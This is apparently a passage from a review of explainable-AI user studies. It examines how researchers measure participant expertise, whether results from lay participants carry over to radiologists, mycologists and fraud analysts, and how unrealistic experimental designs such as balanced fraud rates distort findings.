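Self-ratings are easy to collect, and Ziadeh and Knoche found that most studies that measured knowledge relied on them. Gaube and colleagues asked doctors to rate their knowledge of AI from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with 1.34 times the odds of a correct diagnosis. But people probably rate themselves against those around them, so a 4 from a radiologist and a 4 from a machine-learning engineer are unlikely to reflect the same level of knowledge.

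Many researchers don't appear to ask participants whether they have a technical background. Peters and Carman classed 152 studies as testing only lay users, and 107 of these gave no sign that anyone had asked. Some of the "lay" participants may therefore have been programmers.

Another option is to ask colleagues whom they would consult. Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues (2002), in *Performance-Based Assessment of Expertise*, warned that this can favour people who are well known or well liked. Colleagues also may not know who tends to be right if nobody finds out how the decisions turned out.

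To establish expertise by measuring performance, researchers need to use cases that participants judge without help. In Gaube and colleagues' study, the advice was always correct, and a diagnosis counted as accurate if it matched the advice. A doctor who accepted all the advice without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. The radiologists' higher accuracy could therefore reflect better reading of X-rays, more willingness to accept correct advice, or both.

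### When experience produces skill

Years of experience can improve performance much more in some professions than in others. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in Experts*, reviewed research on many professions and argued that the task explains much of the difference. He found good performance among weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters and test pilots, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and people who select job candidates. Physicians and nurses had mixed records. People tended to do well when the task concerned things rather than human behaviour, when similar problems recurred, and when they received feedback.

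Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a compatible view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, despite coming from opposing traditions. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied how people such as firefighters make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that an intuitive judgement deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain regularities that allow prediction, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with feedback. A person's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds. They added that professionals can be skilled at only some of their tasks.

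Lending meets these conditions only partly. Defaults may follow patterns, but a credit officer learns of a default months or years after approving the loan. If the bank rejects Cora, the officer never learns whether she would have repaid. After twenty years, an officer could know the bank's policy well but still know little about which rejections were mistakes. Even the radiologists may get less feedback than their title suggests. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman writes that radiologists learn little about the diseases they miss, while anaesthetists quickly see the effects of their actions.

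Two popular tasks in explanation research, predicting reoffending and screening job applicants, are close to the work of professions on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Replacing online workers with parole officers, who would use the system, would make a study of reoffending more relevant to parole offices. But the officers might not be much better than the online workers at predicting who will reoffend.

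### Scoring judges without knowing the right answers

A direct test of accuracy is often impossible, for example when a bank has no outcomes for the loans it refused. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise*, proposed a measure that doesn't need right answers. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio builds on an idea from the statistician William Cochran. An expert should give different ratings to cases that differ, and similar ratings to the same case when it comes up again. The ratio is

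discrimination / inconsistency.

Calculating it requires each person to rate every case at least twice. Discrimination is the variance of the person's average ratings across cases, multiplied by the number of times they rated each case. Inconsistency is the variance among repeated ratings of the same case, averaged over the cases. The multiplication makes the two quantities equal on average if the ratings are pure noise.

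Suppose three credit officers rate the risk of three applications from 1 to 10, twice each:

| Officer | Safe application | Middling application | Risky application | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Ben | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Carl | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

Ana's average ratings are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5. Their variance is 9, and doubling this gives 18. Her two ratings of each application differ by one point, so their variance is 0.5. Ben's ratings of the same application differ about as much as his ratings of different ones, so his ratio is 1.

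The measure needs both parts because an officer could be perfectly consistent by giving every application a 5, or could spread the ratings widely by choosing them at random.

Carl has the same ratio as Ana even though he has the risks backwards and would lend to the worst applicants. An officer who rated applicants by height could also score well. Weiss and Shanteau accepted that consistently using a wrong rule produces a high ratio, and treated a high ratio as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. The ratio is more useful for ruling people out. A supposed specialist who scores near 1 on a reasonable number of varied cases should probably not count as an expert in a study.

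The ratio also has practical problems. Doctors may recognise a striking X-ray the second time they see it and repeat their answer from memory. If participants can see AI advice, someone who copies it will look highly expert, because most models give the same output for the same case. Researchers would therefore have to collect the ratings before introducing the AI.

### Emergency physicians, imaging students and an unchecked panel

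Emergency physicians who read X-rays have the medical credentials of domain experts and do the task regularly. Gaube and colleagues label them "non-task experts", which is reasonable if they are compared with radiologists, but they would be experts compared with online workers. Gaube and colleagues also note that doctors without radiology training often have to read X-rays alone at night and at weekends. A hospital that wants a tool for those shifts should test it on these doctors, however researchers label them, because results from radiologists might not transfer.

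O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues (2026), in *Describe or Direct?*, studied 20 final-year medical imaging students who had done about 43 weeks of clinical placements and had about 10 left. The students were fixing staff rosters, a job that usually falls to a senior member of a department, rather than interpreting scans, at which they would have been near-experts. A language model either described what was wrong with a roster or suggested how to fix it.

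O'Callahan and colleagues chose the students partly because they had little experience of rostering, and called them novices in rostering systems. The label fits their task expertise, but the students knew how imaging departments work, which most lay participants don't. The students preferred the suggested fixes, but a manager who has written rosters for years might want only a description of the problem. O'Callahan and colleagues say their findings may not hold for people with more experience.

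The last case is an app that rewrites medical notes in plain language, so its "explanations" are of the notes, not of an AI's decisions. Lamb (2026), in *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, asked 15 "healthcare professionals" whether ten of the app's outputs were clinically safe. He recruited them through his professional network and through Prolific, an online research platform, using its occupation filters. He acknowledges that he relied on their own reports of their background and did not verify their credentials. Four of the 15 were medical writers, who may well be experts at judging whether a text is clear but are less obviously experts at judging whether it is safe.

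The panel rated 87.3% of outputs as safe, counting each reviewer's verdict separately, and Lamb describes their agreement as substantial. But two reviewers who each flagged a random 12.7% of outputs would agree with each other

0.873² + 0.127² = 77.8%

of the time, and the actual figure was 78.1%. The reviewers agreed that most outputs were safe, but hardly more than chance would predict on which ones were not. Lamb attributes a similar sign of weak agreement in the ratings to the outputs being uniformly good. That may be right, but then the panel never faced an output bad enough to show whether they could recognise one. Adding a few notes with deliberate, dangerous errors would have tested the reviewers as well as the app, and would have made their unverified credentials matter much less.

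### Describing what people know and need

These cases are hard mainly because one word has to cover several facts about a person. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, propose dropping labels such as "expert", "novice" and "end user" in favour of describing what people know and, separately, what they need. They distinguish three types of knowledge:

- Formal knowledge comes from long education, such as the theory of credit risk.
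- Instrumental knowledge is knowing how to apply theory and use tools, such as a bank's scoring software.
- Personal knowledge comes from a person's own experience and values, and is hard to write down.

Each type of knowledge can concern machine learning, the domain of the data, or the "milieu" (the physical and social setting), which gives nine combinations. Cora has no formal knowledge of lending, but she has personal knowledge that no credit officer has, such as why she needs the money and how secure her job is. She would still count as a novice on a scale from novice to expert.

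Suresh and colleagues divide needs into three levels: long-term goals (understanding and trusting the model), shorter-term objectives such as improving a model or contesting a decision, and immediate tasks such as judging whether a particular prediction is reliable. They object that role labels are a poor guide to these needs. "Model consumer", for example, covers both doctors and patients, who probably need different explanations. Conversely, people with very different knowledge can share a need. Cora, her lawyer and an activist might all want to contest the bank's decision, and a credit officer deciding whether to follow the model has to judge its reliability just as they do.

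Suresh and colleagues applied the framework to 58 papers and found that it could describe the people in them consistently. This shows that the vocabulary is usable, but not that people with different profiles respond differently to explanations, which someone generalising from a study needs to know. The framework is also too fine-grained for sorting participants into groups. Recording only whether a person had each of the nine combinations would still allow 2⁹ = 512 possible profiles, more than most of these studies had participants.

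Ziadeh and Knoche's proposal is less ambitious and easier to adopt. They want every study to report its participants' domain, AI and data-analysis expertise, and to back up self-ratings with more objective indicators such as education, role, certificates and years of experience. They also want researchers to repeat earlier studies with different groups of users. They concede that years and certificates may misrepresent what people know, and Gaube and colleagues' result for years of experience suggests this weakness is serious.

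The larger gap in the scheme is that it doesn't ask about task expertise. If Gaube and colleagues had reported only what it asks for, the emergency physicians and the radiologists would have differed in domain expertise only by job title, since both groups were doctors with about ten years of experience. Researchers could fill the gap by asking participants how often they make the judgement being studied and how they find out whether they were right. A short test without AI would be better still. Experiments with a no-AI condition already collect this information for one group, and giving everyone a few cases without AI at the start would provide it for the rest.

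## Whether findings from lay participants hold for experts and other groups

Few user studies involve domain experts, so a bank or hospital that relies on this research is mostly applying results from non-experts to its own staff.

Researchers have used two methods to test whether results carry over. Some draw participants from one pool and have them judge either familiar or unfamiliar material. Others give the same material to groups who know different amounts about it. The first method also changes the task, and in the second, the groups usually differ in more than expertise, such as in age, motivation and how researchers recruited them.

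### Familiar and unfamiliar material

Anyone who grew up with the digits 0 to 9 is an expert at reading them, because years of practice have taught them how much a handwritten 2 can vary and still be a 2. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) used this expertise in an experiment with 96 native English speakers from the US, the UK and Ireland. Participants judged a neural network's readings of familiar digits and of digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Before each part, they saw a standard image of every digit with its label. They then saw 21 handwritten digits, each with the network's answer and three similar digits from its training data as an explanation. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the answer was correct.

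| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right answers (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Agreement with wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right answers recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of explanations for right answers (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for wrong answers (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
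| Time spent on each right answer | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time spent on each wrong answer | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The average ratings of right and wrong answers were 2.65 points apart on the familiar digits but 1.11 apart on the Kannada digits. People also missed most of the network's errors in Kannada, agreeing with its wrong answers 57% of the time. The percentages for right answers probably leave out ratings at the midpoint of the scale, because they are based on 1,144 and 1,097 judgements, and 96 people judging 12 answers each would give 1,152. If the percentages for wrong answers leave them out too, the 57% covers only the judgements in which people took a side.

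Even so, they rated the explanations for those errors slightly more helpful than explanations for errors on familiar digits. This is another reason to be cautious about ratings from people who don't know the subject.

Everyone in the experiment saw explanations, so it shows that unfamiliar material makes errors harder to catch, but not whether unfamiliarity changes the effect of explanations. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples helped people judge right answers in Kannada but did not help them catch errors. Neither conclusion follows without a condition in which people saw the AI's answers without explanations. For familiar digits, they cite an earlier experiment with such a condition, in which people who saw examples rated the network's errors as less incorrect than people who didn't. The two experiments don't show whether that effect is larger or smaller for an unfamiliar script.

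The Kannada digits may also simply have been harder, though this is less likely because Ford and Keane matched the two sets of images on a measure of visual similarity. Testing people who grew up reading both scripts would be a better check. If they also missed most of the errors in Kannada, the difficulty of the digits would be the cause.

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) included the comparison group that the digit experiment lacked. In the study, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 predicted whether the main tree in an area of forest was spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first task. For each of 32 cases, participants gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the prediction, while the others also saw one of four types of explanation: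 how important each feature was to the model, how much each feature contributed to the prediction, similar cases, or counterfactuals.

Wang and Yin judged the explanations by whether they helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it when it deserved trust. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations achieved none of these goals on the forest task. On the reoffending task, feature contributions achieved more of them, but counterfactuals did not seem to help people calibrate their trust.

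This goes against the idea that people who know less gain more from explanations. Perhaps people need some knowledge to use an explanation. Someone who reads that elevation counted towards a prediction of spruce can make little use of this without knowing where spruces grow.

But the experiment is weaker evidence about expertise than it looks. Participants rated their own knowledge, and people who follow crime in the news may feel knowledgeable without being good at predicting who will reoffend. The tasks also differed in their data, their models and how predictable the outcomes were. Counting the goals achieved on each task does not test whether an explanation's effects differed between them, because similar effects can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance. The smaller sample for the forest task probably matters little, since with equally sized groups it could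 reliably detect effects of about 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for the reoffending task.

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes the participants as having expertise in predicting reoffending but not in the forest task, and attributes the difference in results to expertise. Readers might conclude that feature contributions suit parole officers, although none of this evidence comes from comparing experts with other people.

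### Radiologists and other physicians

Gaube and colleagues compared radiologists with internal and emergency physicians. Both groups saw the same chest X-rays with the same correct advice, with or without an annotation marking where the condition was visible.

Annotations improved accuracy by 5.66% among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.41% among the radiologists (p = 0.120). The paper's title and abstract emphasise the benefit to the non-radiologists, but one significant result and one non-significant result do not establish that the two groups differ. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2, so the 95% interval for the difference of 2.25 runs from roughly −4.7 to +9.2. The data are compatible with a much larger benefit for non-radiologists or with a larger benefit for radiologists. The main regression has no term that lets the effect of annotations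 vary with expertise, so it doesn't resolve this.

The regression lets the effect vary with the supposed source of the advice, which the researchers labelled as either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when the advice was labelled as coming from the radiologist, but by only 2.30 × 0.57 ≈ 1.3 when it was labelled as coming from an AI. For an otherwise average non-radiologist at the start of a career, the AI-label effect raises the probability of a correct diagnosis from about 92% to 94%. The difference between the labels was not significant (p = 0.139), but a hospital considering an AI system should probably not expect the larger effect.

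Accuracy was already high, which left little room for improvement. On the hardest of the six X-rays in the analysis, annotations appeared to help the radiologists substantially as well. The benefit may therefore depend more on whether a doctor finds an image difficult than on whether the doctor is a radiologist, although one X-ray is weak evidence.

The groups differed more clearly in confidence. On a seven-point scale, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident when the advice carried the AI label, while the other physicians were only 0.06 points more confident, so a study of emergency physicians alone would have missed most of the effect. By the same rough calculation, the gap between the groups is about two standard errors.

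*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* reports almost equal gains from AI assistance for experts and non-experts. Ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors, including general oncologists and residents, each predicted whether treatment would control the disease in ten real patients, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP scores. Their sensitivity, the share of positive cases they identified, rose from 68% to 83% among the specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that experts and non-experts gain about equally from AI assistance. The study can't show that they gain equally from explanations, because the doctors never saw the prediction without the SHAP scores.

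### People with and without an AI background

Knowledge of AI can also change how people see an explanation. For *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues recruited 96 students taking an AI course and 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education.

Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves. One gave reasons for its moves in plain language, another only announced them ("I will move right"), and the third displayed the numbers its algorithm used to choose between moves, without labels to show which number belonged to which move. Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot, and their willingness to give it a second chance after a failure.

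The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall, with 5.5 times the odds of a higher ranking than the one that announced its moves. Its rankings did not differ significantly between the online workers and the students, but the groups disagreed about the other two robots. The online workers had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, while the students had about twice the online workers' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher. The students also considered the numerical robot more intelligent than the announcing one. They had learned about this type of algorithm in their course, and Ehsan and colleagues argue that this background made them more inclined to trust numbers that explained nothing.

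The evidence that the two groups agree about the best robot is limited. The students significantly preferred reasons to announcements on all five qualities, but the online workers did so only on friendliness. Developers who tested these explanations on their colleagues would see a much stronger preference for reasons than they could expect from the public. Participants only ranked the robots, so the experiment can't show whether the robots would have helped either group make better decisions.

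Studies of format don't support a simple rule for matching explanations to expertise. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert found in 2021 that lay users preferred visual explanations but understood textual ones better. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found instead that people with high expertise understood text better than graphs, while non-experts' ratings of the two did not differ. The studies used different visual designs, so both results may be right, but a designer who generalised from either study could easily choose the wrong format.

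### Why experts may respond differently

Experts often know things that the model does not. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024), 39 people thought aloud while looking at explanations of a model that classified mushrooms as edible or not. Thirteen were mycologists or experienced amateurs, and the rest were students of computing, social sciences or humanities. The explanations included SHAP, LIME, rules and counterfactuals.

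All thirteen experts objected that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species. They judged the explanations by whether the underlying data matched what they knew about mushrooms, and when a chart conflicted with their knowledge, they stopped evaluating it. Many also suggested how better data might improve the model. Most of the students could not check the explanations against their own knowledge in this way. Those who knew little about mushrooms had only the explanations to inform them about the model's output, and these were not enough. Some students said they would set aside their own knowledge of mushrooms in favour of the AI's.

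The experts dismissed the explanations and questioned whether the dataset represented real mushrooms. It included artificial specimens generated from a smaller number of real observations, so the model's 99.97% accuracy on that dataset does not show that the experts were wrong. The students' comments were more useful for improving the layout and wording of the charts.

However, some experts talked about mushrooms because they couldn't read the charts, so not all of their resistance was informed criticism. Bobek and colleagues also warn that the students may have deferred to their interviewers, who taught at their university. The interviews don't show which group would have made safer decisions with the model.

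In Haag's meta-analysis, explanations helped in all three experiments in which people judged mushrooms. The interviews give a reason to doubt that mycologists would benefit in the same way. If the model uses features that mycologists consider irrelevant to identifying the species, explaining those features more clearly gives them more reason to ignore the model.

An expert can also understand an explanation but have no use for it. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, studied how judges respond to counterfactual explanations of a risk assessment for defendants. The title's question is a reasonable objection, because a judge has to decide about the actual defendant, and it may not matter that someone with a shorter record would have received a lower score. The same kind of explanation is obviously useful to a rejected applicant like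 Cora.

Experts may also lose accuracy simply because they have less to gain from being persuaded. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and an explanation raises the share of advice novices follow by 10 percentage points, for both right and wrong advice. Their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. If experts already follow all the right advice, the explanation can only make them follow more of the wrong advice. If they follow 10 points more of it, their accuracy falls by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points.

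These are the effects in the earlier example of novices and specialists, and they can arise even when both groups are equally persuadable. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matters when applying findings from one group to another, because a study of novices can correctly measure how persuasive an explanation is and still get the sign of its effect on specialists wrong.

Experts may be harder to persuade than novices, and their trust may depend on different things. Ford and Keane describe a 2020 study by Nourani, King and Ragan in which domain experts trusted a system more if they saw its correct answers before its errors. The order made no such difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing several errors. Ford and Keane also cite a study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, which found that explanations increased trust among domain experts but not among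 non-experts. A bank that tested a system only on novices could therefore miss how much a few early mistakes would reduce its officers' trust.

Experts and novices differ in more than knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much knowledge itself matters. One way to find out is to give some novices the relevant knowledge. In a 2022 experiment by Dikmen and Burns, also described by Ford and Keane, non-experts made lending decisions with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who were also told why each factor mattered to the decision made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted it less. This suggests that knowledge itself makes people more critical of AI advice, though learning a few facts about lending is not equivalent to years of experience as a credit officer.

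### Culture and personality

Participants can differ in culture as well as expertise. In 2024, Peters and Carman published a separate review of more than 200 user studies, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*. Most of the studies had sampled only Western populations, yet drew conclusions about people in general. Peters and Carman cite psychological research that found differences in how people from Western and non-Western countries explain things, and argue that researchers wrongly assume everyone needs the kinds of explanation that suit Westerners.

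The review establishes that the samples are narrow, but it is less clear how much this distorts the results. A difference in how people explain events does not by itself show that adding feature attributions or counterfactuals has different effects in different countries. Experiments that gave people in several countries the same task could measure this, but they would have to separate culture from familiarity with the material. Many people in southern India know Kannada digits, for example, while most people in Ireland do not, so the two groups' results could differ even if they approached explanations in the same way.

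Personality may also affect how people use AI explanations. Cau and Spano's loan experiment compared people with high and low need for cognition, a trait that describes how much people enjoy effortful thinking and that might affect how carefully they study explanations. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or cognitive load. Both gave the applicant's details the highest priority, then the explanations, then the AI's prediction and other information about it.

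This result doesn't rule out that explanations help one group more, because two groups can be equally accurate overall and still gain different amounts from explanations. Each of the experiment's six conditions had only about 48 people. If half of them scored high, testing whether one type of explanation helped high scorers more would mean comparing four groups of about 24. The 95% interval around that comparison would extend about 0.8 standard deviations either way, while the average added effect of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis was only 0.09.

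Ehsan and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that people's general trust in AI and their attitude to mental effort can influence how they perceive explanations. But the evidence is too weak to justify adapting explanations to someone's personality. It would make more sense for a bank, for example, to ask what its staff know about lending than to test their personalities.

### When lay samples are enough

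Researchers have good reason to use lay samples when members of the public will use the explanations. A lender that wants to explain rejections to its customers learns little from testing the wording on credit officers, who already know the terms. Ehsan and colleagues chose online workers partly because they wanted to compare people who might build AI systems with consumers who might use them.

Even then, the lay participants have to resemble the intended public. The online workers in that study were 25 or younger and used smartphones and laptops every day. Cora is much older and, unlike someone reading about a fictional applicant, has a stake in the answer. A lender could test its explanations on past applicants, who are still lay people but resemble its customers much more than an online sample does.

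Lay samples can also be informative about professionals if the outcome depends mainly on the display, as response times did in Lage and colleagues' experiments about fictional aliens. If a display is so cluttered that most people can't find the relevant number, a credit officer will probably struggle too. But the officer may recognise a standard lending term that lay participants have to look up, so the display may not slow both groups by the same amount.

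Lay samples are hardest to justify when the question is whether explanations improve professional decisions. The direct evidence does not show that experts always benefit less, and in Gaube and colleagues' data, experts could benefit either more or less than non-experts. But the mycologists used information that the students did not have. That kind of information determines which of an AI's errors people can catch, and a study of participants who lack it can't measure how they would use it.

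Professional status does not help much with material outside a person's practice. Ford and Keane cite research in which fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices with fingerprints, but behaved like novices when identifying inverted faces. If a bank asks its credit officers to use an unfamiliar type of data, such as satellite images of farms, results from lay participants may be a better guide to the officers' first attempts than their own record with ordinary loan files. Those results would become a worse guide as the officers gained experience and learned which of their decisions had been right.

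## Simplified scenarios compared with working conditions

A study can recruit real credit officers and still differ from their work at a bank in most other ways. Participants may see far more bad loans and have fewer options than they do at work, and they may never find out whether they were right. Researchers have rarely measured how much these simplifications change the results. The best evidence comes from two experiments on payment fraud, because the same three analysts used the same explanation methods in both.

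### Three fraud analysts, two experiments

The analysts reviewed purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer's model gives each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves purchases that score below 500 and rejects those above 617, so analysts mostly see the uncertain cases in between. They can look at details such as the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the history of the card.

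In the first experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts judged 200 purchases without the model's score and then 200 with it. They then judged 300 with each of three kinds of feature attribution: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it. Half of the purchases were fraudulent.

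The analysts got 62.0% right without the score and 51.0% with it, which is about what they would get by guessing on such a sample. When they also saw explanations, they got between 56.5% and 59.7% right. The explanations seemed to recover some of the accuracy they lost with the score, but the analysts still did best without the model's help.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the abstract suggests. Jesus and colleagues say there that all three methods improved accuracy over the score alone, but report in their results that the improvement was not statistically significant. Pooling the three methods and treating every decision as independent gives an added effect of the explanations of about 7 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 15.

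For the second experiment, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tried to get closer to the analysts' normal work. (They describe the 2021 gain as statistically significant, which contradicts the original report.) They made several changes:

- They used the real fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%.
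- They let analysts escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- They measured lost revenue as well as accuracy.
- They increased the sample to 500 purchases per condition.
- They added two placebo conditions, one with explanations made of randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| Condition | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest purchases blocked | Escalated | Revenue lost | Mean time |
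|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Score only | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
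| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

This time the score improved accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, error rates or lost revenue between the score alone and the score with any of the three explanation methods. Placebo explanations also led to similar decisions.

SHAP made the analysts about 16 seconds slower per purchase, and TreeInterpreter made them about 14 seconds slower. These times include an assumed ten-minute penalty for every escalation. SHAP's escalation rate was 1 percentage point higher than in the score-only condition, which accounts for 6 of its 16 seconds. Without the penalty, each method still added about 10 seconds per purchase, or nearly three hours of work per thousand purchases. About 22 of the 28 seconds that the score seemed to save also came from the penalty, because analysts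 escalated fewer purchases, rather than from faster reviews.

The analysts became more confident, although their decisions did not improve. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions without the score and 24% with it, according to Amarasinghe and colleagues' 2022 preprint. With explanations, this rose to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. The placebos did not raise confidence in this way, and the analysts rated the information they were given with them as worse than in any other condition, even though it included the same purchase data and score as before. The analysts could evidently tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but this did not measurably change their decisions.

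### Accuracy at different fraud rates

The share of fraud in a sample can determine which condition looks best, even if people behave in exactly the same way. Accuracy on this task is

fraud rate × share of frauds caught + (1 − fraud rate) × share of honest purchases approved.

With the score alone, the analysts caught 49.3% of frauds and approved 88% of honest purchases. With LIME, they caught only 38.7% of frauds but approved 92% of honest purchases. At a fraud rate of 15%, this gives

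- score only: 0.15 × 49.3 + 0.85 × 88 = 82.2%
- LIME: 0.15 × 38.7 + 0.85 × 92 = 84.0%.

(The observed accuracy for LIME was 83.2%, probably because its sample contained slightly more fraud.) At a fraud rate of 50%, the same behaviour gives

- score only: 0.5 × 49.3 + 0.5 × 88 = 68.7%
- LIME: 0.5 × 38.7 + 0.5 × 92 = 65.4%.

LIME performs better only if less than about 27% of purchases are fraudulent. The observed differences were not significant, so LIME may not make analysts more lenient. But a researcher who balances the sample for convenience could still recommend the wrong condition, even with perfect measurements of how people behave.

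Accuracy is a poor measure even when a study uses the real fraud rate. An analyst who approved every purchase would catch no fraud but would still be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any condition in the table.

### What a mistake costs

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but the retailer loses much more from approving a fraud than from blocking an honest customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the revenue from each decision.

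Take a $100 purchase. If it is honest and the analyst approves it, the retailer earns $100 now and, by their estimate, $300 from the customer's later purchases. If the analyst blocks it, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale, since the customer may just try another card, and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases. The expected loss is

0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80.

Blocking a fraud earns nothing and costs nothing. Approving one costs $300, which covers the goods, the card companies' charges, possible penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. The measure, called percent dollar regret, is the share of the possible revenue that analysts lose through their mistakes:

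1 − realised revenue / possible revenue.

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 purchases of $100 each, 17 of them honest. The possible revenue is 17 × $400 = $6,800. If the analyst blocks two honest purchases and approves one fraud, the retailer loses $80 on each blocked purchase and $300 on the fraud, for a total of $460, or 6.8% of possible revenue. Approving everything would be right 85% of the time but would lose $900, or 13.2%.

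(The expanded formula that Amarasinghe and colleagues print has a sign error. It adds the value of an approved fraud, −3 times the price, to the losses, so each missed fraud would count as a gain. They must have calculated their results correctly, because the printed version would give a negative loss of about 4% for the score-only condition if all purchases were the same size.)

With these costs, the analyst should block a purchase once the probability of fraud exceeds 80 / (80 + 300) = 21%, because approving it then has a higher expected cost than blocking it. An analyst who wanted to maximise accuracy would block it only above 50%.

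They also change the comparison between LIME and the score alone. With equal-sized purchases and a fraud rate of 15%, the error rates in the table imply a loss of 9.7% of revenue with LIME and 9.1% with the score alone, even though accuracy was higher with LIME. The measured losses were further apart, at 11.6% and 8.9%, perhaps because the frauds that analysts missed with LIME happened to be expensive. These differences were not significant either.

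The dollar figures are partly guesswork. Amarasinghe and colleagues chose them after the experiment, using the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts, and assumed a 50% chance of losing a sale because they couldn't determine it from the data. They tried many other values, including setting the cost of an approved fraud at one to six times the price, and none produced a significant difference between conditions. The analysts also said their priorities vary by client and season, so a busy period like Black Friday might need a different measure.

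### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues present their result as drastically different from the earlier one and attribute the difference to their more realistic design. The change of measure can't explain the difference, since the gain in accuracy disappeared too. The fraud rate doesn't explain it in any simple way either. Applying the 2021 error rates to a sample with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of about 72% with the score alone and between 78% and 81% with explanations, which preserves almost all of the apparent benefit.

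The error rates themselves must therefore have changed, most of all in the score-only condition. In 2021, analysts with only the score caught 25% of frauds and blocked 19.6% of honest purchases. In the second experiment, the figures were 49.3% and 12%, so there was much less lost accuracy for explanations to recover.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic fraud rate could have caused the poor performance in 2021, because analysts expect fraud to be rare among the purchases they review. The earlier data fit this idea. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, but the analysts blocked only 19% to 26% of all purchases, depending on the condition. If they were used to blocking about that many at work, they would have missed most of the fraud. But they had the same expectations in every condition, so those expectations don't explain why they did worse with the score than without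 it.

Practice may also have contributed, since the analysts had already used the explanations in an earlier experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the fraud rate, the options and the sample together, so their results cannot show which change mattered most. The option to escalate is a less likely cause, because analysts with the score escalated only 2% to 3% of purchases.

Chance could also explain why the pooled added effect on accuracy fell from about +7 points in 2021 to about 0 in the second experiment (95% interval roughly −4 to +4). The difference is 7.5 points, but its interval runs from about −1 to +16, which includes zero. The evidence that the effect of the score changed is much clearer. The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost 6 in the second experiment, a gap of about three standard errors.

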